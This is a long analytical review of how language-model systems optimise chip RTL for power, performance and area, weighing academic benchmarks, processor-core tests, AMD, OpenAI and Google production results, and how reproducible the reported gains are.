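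Comparing systems at equal cost can also change the explanation for a gain. Papers on several earlier systems attribute their gains to an organised library of lessons from past designs. *ARES* tested such a library against a plain list of the same lessons, using two models on three circuits. The organised library did better in four of the six cases and worse in two, and neither version did much better than having no lessons.

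Synthesis runs need a separate limit, since they often take more time than the model calls. *PRISM* gives every method in its ablation tests the same number of Design Compiler runs. Choosing randomly among the versions that passed simulation reached 0.72 on the paper's combined score, almost three quarters of the full system's 0.98. The learned selection rule adds the rest, but training it required synthesising several variants of each of about 10,000 modules, and the limit doesn't count those runs.

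*Meta-RTL* sets a limit of 50 synthesis runs and about $6 of model calls per design, but the cost still differed between systems. For all 20 designs, RTLScout cost $12, *Meta-RTL*'s final program $22.50 and Dr. RTL $75. Developing the *Meta-RTL* program cost an estimated $510 more, which its savings over Dr. RTL would cover after about 200 designs. Papers should therefore report actual spending as well as the limit.

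### A fuller report of one result

POET's headline result is the lowest power on all 40 circuits, but Ping and colleagues publish enough detail for a more useful account.

POET used GPT-4o-mini, Yosys and a 45 nm library. For each circuit, it created an initial population of ten versions and then up to 100 more, plus repairs. Each search started from whichever of the benchmark's two versions used more power, which favours the power figure. All 40 final circuits passed simulation and an equivalence check, so there were no failures to exclude. Relative to the starting versions, the results were:

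| Measure | Geometric mean | Median | Middle half of the circuits | Worst circuit | Circuits that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −42% | −30% | −58% to −13% | 0% | 0 |
| Area | −20% | −10% | −33% to −3% | +163% | 6 |
| Delay | −15% | −8% | −25% to 0% | +169% | 9 |

Eleven circuits became larger, slower or both, and `gray` had the largest increase in both area and delay. A typical circuit used 30% less power and had about a tenth less area and delay, while a few circuits improved far more. These ranges show differences between circuits. Ping and colleagues give one result for each circuit, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. The six *ARES* runs suggest that it could be large.

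## Do the gains carry over to larger designs and whole processors?

Most of the circuits described so far perform a single calculation. In a larger design, a saving in one block reduces the total only in proportion to that block's share. If a multiplier takes up 5% of a processor core, making it 20% smaller saves 1% of the core's area. Making it faster doesn't allow a faster clock unless the multiplier is on the critical path. Larger gains in a processor's speed usually come from changing how it executes programs, for example by starting several instructions at once. The size of these gains depends on which programs the processor runs.

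### Model-written multipliers and engineers' versions

FormalRTL, the system that writes RTL from a C program and proves each piece correct, works on floating-point blocks of the kind found in AI chips. Li and colleagues compared two of its multipliers with versions that engineers had optimised. One multiplies standard 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the other uses HiFloat8, an 8-bit format from Huawei's Ascend AI chips. These are the results after layout with OpenROAD and a 45 nm library:

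| Multiplier | Area, model (µm²) | Area, engineer (µm²) | Delay, model (ns) | Delay, engineer (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFloat8 | 1,015 | 743 | 3.29 | 1.78 |
| 16-bit | 1,629 | 1,343 | 3.54 | 2.50 |

FormalRTL's HiFloat8 multiplier is 37% larger and 85% slower than an engineer's, and its 16-bit multiplier is 21% larger and 42% slower. Other modules showed a similar pattern. But FormalRTL used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which are weak by current standards, and it didn't search for a smaller or faster version once the code was correct. The gap therefore isn't evidence that current optimisation systems would do worse than an engineer.

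The size of a reported gain depends heavily on the baseline. An optimiser that started from the model's HiFloat8 multiplier would cut area by 27% and delay by 46% just by matching the engineer's design.

The longest design in the same experiments, a 16-bit adder, has about 1,130 lines of RTL. The models never produced a correct version when they had to write and debug it as a single task, with a budget of about 30 repairs. Most attempts succeeded when FormalRTL built it piece by piece. On a design of about 210 lines, dividing the work only increased the number of repairs.

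Size remains a problem even when a design is divided into parts, because the whole works only if every part does. If each of 20 parts independently succeeds 95% of the time, all 20 succeed only 36% of the time. Timing requirements also made the task harder. The top module of the HiFloat8 adder succeeded in every run as purely combinational logic, but in only 70% of runs when the specification required registers.

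### OpenAI's test on two processor cores

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports tests on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processor cores that use RISC-V, an instruction set anyone may implement. In the first task, a model receives a core's RTL and has to make the core run programs faster. In the second, it receives only a written specification and an interface template, and designs the core itself. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a total of 9,881 scored runs across five models, both tasks, both cores and several token budgets.

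A design scores zero if it fails the functional check or takes up more than 16 times the area of the original core, according to another Chinese site, 雷峰网, in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*. For the others, the score is based on the geometric mean, over a set of test programs, of

instructions per cycle × estimated clock frequency.

This product is the number of instructions the core completes per second. Yosys estimates the frequency. The model can't see the test programs, so it can't tune the core to them.

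Suppose a core completes 0.25 instructions per cycle on one program and 0.36 on another. The geometric mean is 0.30, so at 400 MHz the core averages 120 million instructions per second. A rewritten version completes 0.64 and 0.81 instructions per cycle on the same programs, with a geometric mean of 0.72, but its clock runs at only 300 MHz. It averages 216 million instructions per second, which makes it 80% faster, although a test that measured only clock speed would have rejected it.

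GPT-6.2 Astra used about 112,000 tokens per run and had the highest average score for rewriting both cores. On PicoRV32, its score was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series. When it designed the cores from the specification, its average normalised score was above 0.7 for PicoRV32 and about 0.75 for Ibex. 凤凰网 doesn't explain what a score of 1 represents, so these scores can't be converted into a speed-up.

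The token budget may have held the scores down. It was smaller than the number of tokens *COEVO* used on a single small circuit.

For both cores, all five models scored higher when they designed the core from the specification than when they rewrote the existing one. 雷峰网 suggests that existing code restricts the model. A rewrite has to fit the way the core already stores its state and controls its instructions, whereas a new design can arrange the pipeline freely.

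But the new designs also had fewer functions to implement. OpenAI notes that they could leave out features such as performance counters and some additional instructions. A performance counter records, for example, how many cycles have passed, which helps programmers find where a program spends its time. A 64-bit counter needs 64 flip-flops and logic to add one to the stored value. Each extra instruction complicates the decoder and may add another input to the logic that selects the result, which can lengthen the critical path. A design that fails the functional check scores zero, so the check evidently did not require these features.

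The published scores fit both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, OpenAI could require the same features in both tasks, or let the models remove the same features from the existing core.

The area limit is also loose. Extra logic does not lower the score as long as the core stays below 16 times its original area, so a core that is 15 times as large and 60% faster scores higher than one that is 10% larger and 50% faster. A model can therefore add a deeper pipeline, large prediction tables and several parallel arithmetic units. Such a core may suit a laptop, but many small cores go into products where area and power matter more than speed, and the score does not include power.

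The test estimates the clock frequency before layout, which makes timing less certain for a large core because its wires are longer. OpenAI says a test closer to production would need stricter functional requirements, area limits, and timing checks after physical synthesis, which takes the positions of the gates into account. The large number of runs makes the average scores on these two cores more precise, but it doesn't show how the models would do on other cores.

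### A speed-up that later reversed

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, October 2026) describes a processor core that language-model agents developed at the University of Tokyo. The researchers tested it on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic. The agents did the detailed design and wrote the RTL, but a person set the goals, suggested directions such as executing instructions out of order, and decided when to stop. The study therefore doesn't show whether the agents would have chosen this architecture themselves.

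The main benchmark was CoreMark, a small program that repeats the same work many times. In the table below, each design's speed is the second column multiplied by the third. Lookup tables are the basic logic elements of an FPGA. VexRiscv and NaxRiscv are existing open-source cores.

| Core | CoreMark iterations per second, per MHz | Clock (MHz) | Iterations per second | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
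| Starting core, one cycle per instruction | 1.36 | 25 | 34 | – |
| Five-stage pipeline | 2.87 | 100 | 287 | – |
| Two instructions at once, in order | 3.32 | 100 | 332 | – |
| Three at once, out of order | 5.44 | 100 | 544 | – |
| Final core | 5.61 | 130 | 730 | 30,344 |
| VexRiscv | 2.57 | 200 | 514 | 1,935 |
| NaxRiscv | 5.02 | 155 | 778 | about 13,300 |

The final core is about 21 times as fast as the starting core, but that was a very weak baseline. It completed every instruction in one long cycle, which kept its clock at 25 MHz. A five-stage pipeline, a textbook design, made the core more than eight times as fast. The later changes together multiplied its speed by about 2.5.

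At equal clock speed, the final core is 12% faster than NaxRiscv. But NaxRiscv runs at a higher clock frequency, so its published iterations per second are about 6% higher, and it uses less than half as many lookup tables. Some of that frequency advantage probably comes from the hardware, because the published figures for both existing cores come from a faster grade of FPGA. Memory and compiler settings also differed.

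The Tokyo core uses 15.7 times as many lookup tables as VexRiscv and is 42% faster. If VexRiscv were the original core and area were measured in lookup tables, the Tokyo core would fall just within OpenAI's area ceiling.

During development, the agents tried an improved branch predictor, which guesses the path a program will take at each decision. They also added a small memory that records where to continue after a function ends. The modified core needed fewer cycles than the previous version in a test of 10 iterations, but 9.98% more cycles over 8,000 iterations on the FPGA. The agent that made the change rejected it after two runs on the board. A full simulation gave the same cycle count more than three hours later.

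Another agent then simulated the core and counted the cycles in each iteration. From the 2nd to the 237th, the modified core used 2.62% fewer cycles than the original. At the 238th it suddenly slowed down, and from then until the end of the 2,000-iteration simulation it used 10.29% more. The early saving offsets about 60 slow iterations, so the modified core's total cycle count would have exceeded the original's only after about 300 iterations.

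The cause was in another part of the core, the load-wait predictor. An out-of-order core may read from memory before an earlier instruction in the program has finished writing to it. If both use the same address, the read returns an old value and the core has to repeat the read. The load-wait predictor is meant to prevent this by learning which reads should wait.

After a repeated read, this predictor stored the value 7, which made the same read wait for earlier writes to finish. A read that waits doesn't need repeating, and the predictor updated its entry only after a repeat, so the entry stayed at 7 even when waiting was unnecessary. A state that a system can enter but not leave is called an absorbing state. Each waiting read also took up one of the few places for pending memory instructions.

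The agents found the cause of the slowdown by tracing the predictor's contents and changing parts of the design one at a time. The two cores had run slightly different builds of the test program, but the original core ran the modified core's build for 300 iterations without slowing down, which ruled out the build as the cause. When the agents changed the predictor to clear the entry instead of storing 7, the sudden slowdown disappeared in a 400-iteration simulation. The final core includes a fix that needs no extra storage.

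An ordinary functional check would not have caught this fault, because the processor still gives the right answers. Only a long performance test reveals it. For the final core, simulating 8,000 iterations takes 3.91 hours, while the FPGA takes 24.5 minutes, including the time to place and route the design. Simulation time was one obstacle to finding the fault. Another was that nobody could know in advance that 300 iterations, which would take roughly nine minutes to simulate at that speed, would be enough.

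The FPGA flow also exposed a timing problem. One change, which avoids some copying between registers, missed the 7.68 ns clock period by 0.291 ns and would have limited the core to about 125 MHz. The agents moved some of its data out of the instruction queue, and the final core meets the 130 MHz target with 0.003 ns to spare. A benchmark that doesn't check timing after layout does not reward such repairs.

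### From a specification to a finished layout

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on the whole path from a specification to a physical layout, with 24 digital and nine analog tasks. In the digital tasks, the agent chooses the microarchitecture and design-tool settings, then submits a layout. Separate programs test the layout's function, check the physical design, and analyse timing and power after layout. This removes two weaknesses of OpenAI's test, which estimates the clock before layout and doesn't measure power.

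Across 396 runs by six agents, 25.0% of the digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones met all the requirements. Those rates correspond to 72 of 288 digital runs and 38 of 108 analog runs if every agent attempted every task twice, which is consistent with the total. POET succeeded on every small circuit, but its results aren't comparable because it started from working code and didn't have to produce a layout.

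Wong reports that successful runs made substantial gains by changing both the architecture and the physical design. These gains come only from the quarter of digital runs that qualified, and those runs may have had easier tasks. Failure is also more serious than in RTL optimisation, because an agent building a circuit from a specification has no original circuit to fall back on.

Agents often failed when a change at one design stage caused problems at another. For example, an agent might add parallel arithmetic units to finish a calculation in fewer cycles, but signals might then take longer than one clock cycle to travel along the wires between them. The agent must then change the layout, add a register or go back to the smaller design. Agents also failed to repair faults that the tools had already diagnosed. They had the necessary information, so these failures show weaknesses in their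 engineering judgement.

Agents also lost valid designs and earlier gains as they kept making changes. This is partly a weakness of the software around the model. The search systems described earlier automatically keep their best working versions, and an agent could do the same by saving each layout that passes and submitting the best one at the end. That would help only runs that produced a valid design at some point.

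*IC-Atlas* also measures how efficiently an agent improves its design. It plots the best verified quality so far against the computation used, takes the area under the curve, and reduces it according to the share of saved versions that passed the checks. Suppose two agents' quality stays at zero until it jumps to 0.8, after a quarter of the work for the first agent and three quarters for the second. The areas are then 0.6 and 0.2. If only half of the first agent's versions were valid and the reduction is a simple multiplication, its score falls to 0.3. The measure is useful for large designs, where each attempt takes a lot of computing time, but it can give a low score to an agent that takes risks and ends with the better circuit.

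### How large a design can a test handle?

*ChiProgramBench* (2026) covers much larger circuits than most optimisation benchmarks. Its 18 reference designs range from 3,700 to 619,200 cells, and the largest is a graphics processor. The largest circuit in RTL-OPT has about 14,400 cells. An agent has to reconstruct each circuit by applying signals to its pins and observing the outputs. The benchmark then compares the PPA of the agent's design with that of an already optimised reference circuit, which avoids a weak baseline.

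Even so, the task based on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator for neural networks, includes only the convolution and post-processing pipeline because open-source tools can't verify the full design. This limit comes from the test, so a better language model wouldn't remove it.

The functional tests are also short. For one RISC-V core of 61,000 cells, the benchmark's 396 hidden test cases total 163,800 clock cycles, or about 414 each. A single CoreMark iteration on the Tokyo core takes about 178,000 cycles, and the slowdown in the modified version appeared only after more than 40 million cycles. Short cases can check many separate functions but can't reveal a fault that builds up over a long run.

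Agents also score low when tested on the complete design process. In October 2026, NVIDIA and ChipAgents, a startup that automates chip design, released a new benchmark. The best agent, powered by Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. 华尔街见闻 reports in *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测* that ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, attributes the difficulty to the benchmark's coverage of the full design flow. The overall score doesn't show at which stage the agents fail, and it can't be compared with the 25% in *IC-Atlas* because the tasks and pass criteria differ.

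## What have companies reported for production chips?

OpenAI, AMD and Google have used language models on circuits for commercial chips. Professional engineers wrote the original code for these chips, and a company that accepts a faulty rewrite has to pay for the mistake. But the companies publish far less about these circuits than researchers do about public benchmarks.

### AMD's processor blocks

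In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved the power, performance and area (PPA) of key blocks in AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14%. The models rewrote SystemVerilog code for calculation, control and data movement, according to 雷峰网.

AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks over several years. 雷峰网 says that at this stage even a 1% to 2% gain usually takes great effort, which would make 14% remarkable. However, after years of refinement, a block may still contain decisions that nobody has revisited. For example, an engineer may have split a calculation over two cycles because an earlier manufacturing process was too slow to finish it in one. A model that reconsiders the whole block could find such a saving even if the engineers did everything else well.

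Synopsys' commercial tools measured each rewrite's power, performance and area and checked whether it kept the block's behaviour. 雷峰网 reports that OpenAI hasn't said what type of equivalence check the tools ran or how many versions the models tried. The type of check matters because the models also changed control logic and data movement.

雷峰网 illustrates the risk with a common arrangement in which a block holds its result until the receiver signals that it is ready. Suppose result A is held at the output and result B is in a register one stage earlier. If a rewrite removes that register to save area, B has no separate storage and may overwrite A unless the block signals the sender to stop one cycle sooner. A test in which the receiver is always ready would miss this fault, but a sequential equivalence check could find it, provided that its assumptions allow the receiver to pause.

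AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and put others into the production files for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in key blocks of its next flagship CPU.

AMD's decision to manufacture the changes is good evidence that it considers them correct, since a fault found after tape-out can force the company to make a new version of the chip. The decision is weaker evidence about the size of the gain, because AMD would have reason to accept a correct rewrite that saved 2%. The published accounts don't show whether the 14% improvement is among the changes already sent for manufacturing. 雷峰网 also points out that sending a design for manufacturing doesn't provide measurements from a finished chip.

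OpenAI says the joint work achieved in less than five months what normally takes about a year, which would make it at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. But OpenAI compared the work with an estimate of normal progress, not with a second team that worked on the same blocks without the models. The comparison also doesn't show whether the work cost less, because cost would depend on the number of engineers, the model calls and the tool licences as well as the time taken.

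### What the 14% covers

The public figures don't separate the changes in power, speed and area, so the 14% could describe quite different circuits. If it refers to one measure, the block might be 14% smaller with the same power and delay. If it refers to the product of power, delay and area, an equal improvement in all three would be only 4.9% each, because

1 − 0.86^(1/3) = 0.049.

If it is a weighted score, its meaning depends on the weights. Any of these could be useful to AMD, but an engineer choosing between two blocks would need the three separate figures.

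The 14% also applies to a block, not the whole GPU, so its effect on the chip depends on the block's share. If the block took up 5% of the chip's area, making it 14% smaller would reduce that area by only 0.7%. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory might gain almost nothing from a faster block.

凤凰网 also distinguishes between blocks and whole processors. But the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, leaves out "up to" and applies the figure to the GPU design. A reader could easily think the whole GPU is 14% better, which OpenAI did not report.

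The 14% is also a maximum, so the typical gain could be much smaller. If the models improved one block by 14% and nineteen others by 2%, the average would be 2.6%. Neither Chinese account gives the average gain or the number of blocks the models failed to improve.

### OpenAI's own chip

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, which handled the silicon implementation. Language models suggested changes to two of its main calculating parts, the vector unit and the matrix unit.

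In the vector unit, the models worked on floating-point addition and multiplication, conversions between number formats, sums over many values, and special functions. In the matrix unit, they redesigned floating-point operations and low-precision dot products. 雷峰网 lists the methods as trying different logic, moving calculations between pipeline stages, sharing hardware, and storing less data between stages.

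A dot product multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results. 雷峰网 uses one with 16 pairs of 8-bit integers to explain how such changes can help. Adding the 16 products one after another takes a chain of 15 additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, still takes 15 additions, but the longest chain contains only four.

This tree also offers several places for a pipeline register. Each product needs 16 bits, and each level of additions needs one more bit to hold the larger sums:

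| Position of the pipeline register | Values to store | Bits per value | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the multiplications | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| After the first additions | 8 | 17 | 136 |
| After the second additions | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| After the third additions | 2 | 19 | 38 |

Moving the register from the first position to the third saves 184 flip-flops that the clock would otherwise have to drive. But the first pipeline stage then has to complete a multiplication and two additions in one cycle. The best position depends on the clock period and the speed of the multipliers. A synthesis tool that can move registers may also find it, if the engineer turns that option on and the surrounding code allows it.

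Floating-point arithmetic is harder to rearrange because the circuit rounds after each operation. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A rewrite that changes the order of additions can therefore produce slightly different answers. A neural network may tolerate the difference, but an equivalence checker that compares every output bit will reject the rewrite. OpenAI would have to avoid such changes or define which differences it accepts.

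These are the published results for Jalapeño:

| Circuit | Reduction in standard-cell area | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | about 15% | from two cycles to one |
| One adder | about 15% | two cycles, unchanged |
| Vector unit | about 13% | – |
| Matrix unit | about 10% | – |

The multiplier is the most interesting result because its area and latency both fell. Combining two pipeline stages saves area by removing the register between them. But all the logic must then finish in one cycle, which may require the synthesis tool to use larger gates. Probably either the original had time to spare in its two cycles or the new version uses a faster structure. OpenAI did not publish the netlists, so 雷峰网 cannot tell which structure the multiplier uses.

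The shorter latency may not raise throughput. If the original was fully pipelined, both versions deliver one result per cycle, and the new one helps only when another calculation is waiting for that result. The surrounding logic also has to read the result one cycle earlier.

The figures for whole units are more informative than those for the multiplier and adder, which OpenAI may have picked as its best examples. If every circuit the models changed had shrunk by 15%, those circuits would have to make up 87% of the vector unit's standard-cell area to account for its 13% reduction. The changes must therefore have affected most of the unit or saved more than 15% in some places.

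But the 13% and 10% are OpenAI's estimates, and standard-cell area doesn't include memory blocks. If memory took up 30% of the vector unit, a 13% saving in standard cells would reduce the unit's total area by about 9%. The two Chinese accounts give no corresponding figures for power.

The baseline also differs from AMD's, because Jalapeño was a new design and its engineers had not spent years improving the same blocks. They might have found some of the savings themselves in a second generation of the chip. The result is still useful, because a company designing its first chip has little time to look for such savings, but it isn't evidence that the models could save 13% in a mature design.

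### Which model worked on Jalapeño?

凤凰网 reports that OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, while 雷峰网 names o3-mini. OpenAI's June announcement refers only to the company's own models, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The summary of OpenAI's November report mentions GPT-6 Astra, but that model came too late to have contributed to the manufactured chip.

According to ServeTheHome's account of OpenAI's presentation at Hot Chips, an annual chip conference, OpenAI froze Jalapeño's RTL in 2025 and taped out the chip late that year. After an RTL freeze, engineers normally change the code only to fix faults. The savings in the silicon therefore came from models available in 2025. GPT-4o and o3-mini both fit these dates, and OpenAI may have used more than one model before the freeze. Both are weak by current standards, so current models may be able to save more from the same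 starting code.

OpenAI also says that its models helped it move from initial design to tape-out in nine months. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months, which is compatible because it counts from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI credits the speed partly to Broadcom's expertise and to close collaboration between its hardware and software teams, so the nine-month figure doesn't measure how much time the models saved.

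### What the silicon confirmed

During silicon bring-up, engineers power on newly manufactured chips for the first time and check that each part works. 凤凰网 reports that bring-up confirmed the improvements in Jalapeño. By June, samples were running language models in the laboratory at the frequency and power OpenAI had planned for production.

This is much stronger evidence that the rewritten circuits work than a synthesis report would be. A multiplier that produced wrong answers or was too slow for the clock would probably have disrupted the tests. But a rare fault could still be present, as in any chip.

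Bring-up can't directly confirm the 13% saving because OpenAI manufactured only the rewritten vector unit. The finished unit's area is known from its layout, but the area the original would have had is an estimate from design tools. Engineers can measure the finished chip's power, but they have no chip with the original circuits to compare it with.

The same problem applies to tests of the chip's overall performance. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports more work per unit of power and faster responses. Shan and colleagues visited OpenAI's laboratory at the company's invitation and ran their own benchmark. They found that, on several leading open models, Jalapeño beat every NVIDIA, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

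Those results support the claim that Jalapeño is a good chip, but its architecture, memory, networking and software all contribute to them. The chip's speed doesn't show whether the RTL rewrites saved 13% of the vector unit's area.

### Google's TPU circuit

Google reported an earlier case in May 2025. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses Gemini models to rewrite a program repeatedly and automatic tests to score each version. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes using the system on the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the matrix-multiplication unit of a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip.

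Google used AlphaEvolve to try to further reduce the area and power of a TPU circuit that its engineers had already heavily optimised. AlphaEvolve found a simple edit that removed unnecessary bits. The TPU's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming version of the chip.

Novikov and colleagues give no percentage for the saving. They report that the synthesis tools later found the same improvement independently, so the edit probably had little or no effect on the area or power of the finished chip. It made the source code cleaner and the saving visible earlier, which can help engineers who keep working on the circuit.

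Adoption alone is not enough to establish a PPA gain. In this case, Google used a correct edit to an expert baseline in a production design, but the tools would have made the same saving without it. AMD's results are better supported on this point because Synopsys' tools measured PPA after each rewrite.

### What the software vendors offer

Companies that sell chip-design software were using machine learning to improve PPA before language models could write useful RTL. Cadence launched Cerebrus in 2021, which adjusts the settings of synthesis and layout tools and leaves the RTL unchanged. Cadence advertised PPA gains of up to 20%, and its customer Samsung Foundry reported power reductions of more than 8% on some of its most critical blocks.

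Tuning the tools can therefore produce gains as large as those reported for rewritten RTL. If a team tunes the settings for the rewritten circuit but keeps old settings for the original, it will credit the language model with savings that came from tuning. A fair test would give both versions the same tuning effort. The published accounts of AMD's results don't describe how the companies chose the settings.

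Cadence's newer ChipStack AI Super Agent, announced in February 2026, writes designs and testbenches, plans tests and fixes faults. Cadence claims that it makes engineers up to ten times as productive at such tasks. This claim is about working time rather than circuit quality, and a block written in less time may still be larger or run slower.

Synopsys is developing a model called GPT-Synopsys with OpenAI. The companies intend to train it to operate EDA software as a professional engineer does. It would run the tools, read reports on timing, area and verification, and then propose the next version of the circuit.

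Many of the research systems described earlier already give a language model results from such tools. Training could teach a model which reports matter and what to try next, so that it needs fewer attempts. 雷峰网 argues that the practical value of GPT-Synopsys will depend on whether it can avoid expensive verification and layout runs on unpromising versions of a design. OpenAI and Synopsys have announced the plan but no results for the model, so there is no PPA gain to assess yet.

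### Weighing the company evidence

The AMD and Jalapeño results avoid some of the main weaknesses of academic tests. AMD used commercial tools and compared against a baseline that experts had improved for years, so the 14% gain is unlikely to come from removing an artificial addition of zero or an oversized counter. Jalapeño's rewritten circuits exist in working silicon, unlike those in most academic optimisation papers.

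Neither set of results gives a typical saving for a mature design. AMD's baseline is stronger than Jalapeño's, but its main figure is a maximum over blocks. Jalapeño's figures cover whole units, but the design was new and the original circuits were probably easier to improve. The single-digit gains in AMD's CPU blocks may be closer to a typical saving, though how many blocks there were and how they were chosen are also unknown.

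OpenAI says its engineers used the models to speed up Jalapeño's development, so the results reflect the combined work of engineers and models. The results don't show how often the models proposed a useful change without guidance, or how many proposals the engineers rejected.

The companies also have a financial interest in good results. OpenAI sells access to its models and uses the AMD work to demonstrate them. *OpenAI Strikes Landmark Chip Deal with AMD to Power Next-Gen AI* (Gonzales, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy AMD processors over several years and received an option on up to 10% of AMD. AMD benefits if customers expect its next chips to improve quickly.

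This makes the selection of results harder to trust, because both companies benefit from publicising their best block. The figures may still be true, and AMD has a strong reason not to manufacture faulty circuits. AMD could make its selection easier to trust without revealing its circuits by publishing the ratio of new to old area, power and delay for every block on which it tried the models, including those that did not improve.

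## Can another group repeat a reported gain?

A reported gain should be easy to check when the rewritten circuit is available, because the circuit is a text file that another group can synthesise and compare with the original. Some papers, however, give the percentage without the circuit. The set-up may also include commercial tools, a confidential cell library or a language model that runs only on a company's servers, and other groups may not have access to these.

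### Re-measuring a circuit or rerunning the search

The cheaper check is to re-measure the circuit by synthesising the original and the rewrite again. For this, another group needs:

- both versions of the RTL
- the testbench, or the equivalence-checking script and its assumptions
- the synthesis tool's version and script
- the clock period and other constraints
- the cell library, including the voltage and temperature it assumes
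- the input data behind any power figure

Lu and colleagues re-tested RTLRewriter's circuits in this way. The re-test didn't need a language model, so it didn't matter that GPT-4V was out of date by then.

Rerunning the search that found the circuit is a more demanding check. The group also needs the prompts, any library of rules or examples, the exact model version and its settings, the number of attempts and repairs, the rule for choosing the final circuit, and the random seeds. For clock gating, it needs the same input data too. Chang and colleagues found that the selected workload determines which registers their system gates, so a rerun with other data would produce a different circuit as well as a different power figure.

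A rerun will rarely produce the same circuit, so a failure to match a reported gain is hard to interpret. Wang, Ye and colleagues report the best of ten working versions for SymRTLO. If another group generated a single version under identical conditions, it would have a one in eleven chance of beating that result, and its own best of ten would fall short half the time. The *ARES* runs at a fixed reasoning effort achieved reductions ranging from 23% to 63% on one circuit, so a rerun that reached 30% would not contradict a report of 60%.

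Re-measuring a rewrite can confirm that it is better under particular settings, but measuring how often the system finds such rewrites requires running the search repeatedly.

### What four projects released

The table covers three optimisation systems and the RTL-OPT benchmark, as their papers describe them:

| | RTLRewriter | SymRTLO | POET | RTL-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting circuits | released | from RTLRewriter | from RTL-OPT | released |
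| Improved circuits | experts' versions, some of the system's own | a few short examples | measurements only | engineers' versions |
| Tools | Yosys, ABC | Yosys, Design Compiler 2019 | Yosys, OpenSTA | Design Compiler, Yosys |
| Cell library | not named | Synopsys' own | open 45 nm | open 45 nm, included |
| Netlists and tool reports | no | no | no | released |
| Language model | GPT-4V, through a third-party service | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | several models tested |
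| Link to code | test circuits only | none | none | test circuits and scripts |

Missing files have affected comparisons between these systems. In April 2025, Wang, Ye and colleagues wrote that they couldn't test RTLRewriter's generated code because it wasn't public. They also didn't know its exact test cases or cell library. Nine months later, Lu and colleagues tested 12 rewrites that they say RTLRewriter's developers released. The developers may have released them after April 2025, or Wang, Ye and colleagues may have missed them.

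Without RTLRewriter's code, Wang, Ye and colleagues compared averages. SymRTLO's circuits averaged 0.63 times as many wires and 0.67 times as many cells as Yosys's. The published averages for RTLRewriter were 0.69 and 0.77. They conclude that SymRTLO is better, but its averages cover 11 circuits and RTLRewriter's cover a different set of 14. The SymRTLO paper gives figures for both systems on only four circuits, and the two systems tie exactly on all four.

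Tool reports would also help readers resolve errors in published results. One table in the SymRTLO paper lists an 11-state machine with a delay of 0.041 ns and a power of 2.25 mW. Another lists what seems to be the same circuit, with the same area of 833 µm² but a delay of 1.21 ns and a power of 0.042 mW. Since 0.041 ns is roughly the delay of one gate, the first table's delay and power headings are probably swapped. If so, the fall in power from 2.25 to 1.17 mW described earlier was a fall in delay from 2.25 to 1.17 ns, and power fell from 0.041 to 0.025 mW.

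RTL-OPT's release is the most complete of the four. A reader should be able to use the released reports to correct the copying errors in the paper's printed tables without a Synopsys licence. However, the list of released files doesn't include the language models' rewrites, so another group can re-measure the engineers' gains but not the models' scores.

Ping and colleagues give POET's population size, number of generations and repair limit, and all their design tools are free, but they don't state a clock period for the power analysis. A group that assumed 10 ns would get a tenth of the switching power of a group that assumed 1 ns. The percentage savings should change much less, since the same clock applies to both versions of a circuit. Publishing the 40 final circuits would be more useful than any further description of the search, because other groups could measure them with their own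 tools.

### Licences, confidential data and changing models

Only groups with a licence can repeat a result that depends on a commercial tool, and the vendor may also control what they publish. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* comes with scripts for Cadence's tools, released with Cadence's permission. Any group licensed for the same tool versions can use the scripts to repeat the measurements. The paper also states that it does not benchmark the tools themselves. This case doesn't show what other licences allow, and Lu and colleagues published detailed results for Design Compiler by name. A group planning a release should check its contract before the experiments start.

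Chip manufacturers keep the details of their cell libraries secret. For a commercial 12 nm process, the same assessment gives power and wire length relative to one method's result, and slack as a fraction of an undisclosed clock period. Readers can see which method did better, but they can't check the absolute figures or compare them with results from another paper. Open libraries avoid this problem, but the results then describe an older or purely academic process.

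Private designs are a greater obstacle, because outsiders have neither the original code nor the rewritten code. They also don't know which chip to examine for AMD's blocks, because AMD hasn't confirmed which products will use the changes, according to 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. OpenAI's tests on two open-source processor cores would be easier to repeat, since the original cores are public. Another group could re-measure the gains if it had the rewritten cores and the hidden test programs.

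Hosted language models cause problems only when another group tries to rerun an experiment. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4V through Poe, a website that offers models from several companies, and they identify it by a web address rather than a dated version. The company behind such an address can replace or withdraw the model. In their audit of evaluators, Hou and Pan could test all 290 public circuits but couldn't reconstruct which model versions and settings had produced them, so they drew no conclusions about which model was better.

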